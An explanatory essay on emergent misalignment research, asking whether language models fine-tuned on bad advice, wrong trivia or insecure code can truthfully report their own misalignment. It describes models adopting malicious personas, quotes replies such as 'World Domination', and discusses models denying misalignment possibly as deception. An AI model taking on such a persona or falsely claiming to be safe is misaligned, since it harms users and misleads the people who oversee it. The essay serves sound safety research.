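A model can correctly admit to harmful behaviour without self-knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate many different characters from the text it first trains on. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users are in effect talking to that character. On this view, training a model to give reckless financial advice is evidence that the Assistant is someone who would harm people in other ways too, so the model starts to play a generally malicious character.

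Weckauff and colleagues point out that such a model can answer a question about itself without examining itself, simply by writing what a malicious assistant would say. An actor playing a drunk will likewise say "I'm drunk" when the script calls for it, whether or not he has been drinking. But the model's admission can still be a useful warning, because the model's character also determines how it treats users.

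Some of the models' answers sound like lines for a villain. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked models trained to answer trivia questions wrongly what they would do if nobody controlled them, the replies included "World Domination" and "To create chaos". Evil computers in fiction often have these ambitions, and it is not obvious how a model would learn that it has them from getting trivia questions wrong. There is also evidence from inside models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes studies that found features corresponding to personas and showed that these features help cause emergent misalignment.

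Training can also change what a model says about itself while its behaviour stays much the same. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious, and then on bad financial, medical or sports advice. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but their answers were about as harmful. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that making a very small change to a model, or steering it, could closely reproduce the self-awareness that fine-tuning produces. The effect was specific to the subject of the training, which suggests the models may have been adopting a "self-aware persona" for that subject.

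The persona explanation doesn't easily explain the three versions that denied everything. If training on bad legal advice made Qwen play a malicious character, that character should presumably have affected how it described itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest this training strengthened the traits behind harmful behaviour without much strengthening those behind self-description. They found that the direction in the model's internal signals separating harmful from harmless answers was almost unrelated to the one separating bad self-ratings from good ones. But this was also true of the versions that admitted their fault, so it can't explain why the others didn't.

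A malicious character might also lie. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, and deception increased most for nine of their 13 sets of training data. A model that has become more deceptive could claim to be safe for the same reason that it gives bad legal advice. If so, its denial would be closer to a lie than to a sincere mistake, but these experiments don't show which it is. This is a weakness of the persona explanation, because it can account for either a confession or a denial by assuming that the character is frank or dishonest. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how fully it explains AI assistants.

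### Few models and artificial training

It isn't clear why some training data led models to admit to being misaligned and other data led them to deny it. The financial, sports and medical examples came from Turner and colleagues, the legal and security examples from Chua and colleagues, and the insecure code from Betley and colleagues. The difference may therefore be due to how each team wrote its examples rather than to their subject. Betley and colleagues describe Chua's examples as subtly harmful, and a model might learn less about its character from subtle harm than from blatant harm. Chua's team also wrote medical examples, so a simple test would be to train Qwen on those and see whether it still admitted to being misaligned.

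Weckauff and colleagues trained all their versions with the same random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the examples, so training on the same data with a different seed might produce a different self-description. The Llama results make it less likely that the whole pattern is an accident of one run, but they come from the same six datasets.

The insecure-code version's denial is the weakest of the three. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work finding that insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in programming models within the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The Qwen model that Weckauff and colleagues used isn't a programming model. Some of its harmful answers may have come from asking it provocative questions ten times. The denials from the legal and security versions are much harder to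 explain away.

The training is also artificial. Developers rarely fine-tune a model on nothing but bad advice. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Minder and colleagues object that such narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and they recommend mixing in harmless data. A model with a milder or more patchy fault might describe itself differently, and a single question about being "misaligned" could be too crude to capture that fault. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave harmful answers equally often on a standard set of eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed substantially in at least one of eight kinds of bad behaviour.

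How harmful a model looks also depends on the form of the question. The GPT-4.1 models trained on wrong trivia answers looked most harmful when they had to choose between two words and least harmful when they gave a number. The insecure-code version of Qwen looked perfectly aligned when it chose between two descriptions, but not when it rated itself. A developer who asked only one of these questions could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

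Newer models may also be harder to make harmful in this way. The two most recent models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, became the least misaligned, and Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. That may be partly because the researchers' training method adjusted less of it than of the other models. The researchers measured the models' behaviour but didn't ask them to describe themselves, so we can't tell from their results whether a newer model that did become harmful would be any better at reporting it.
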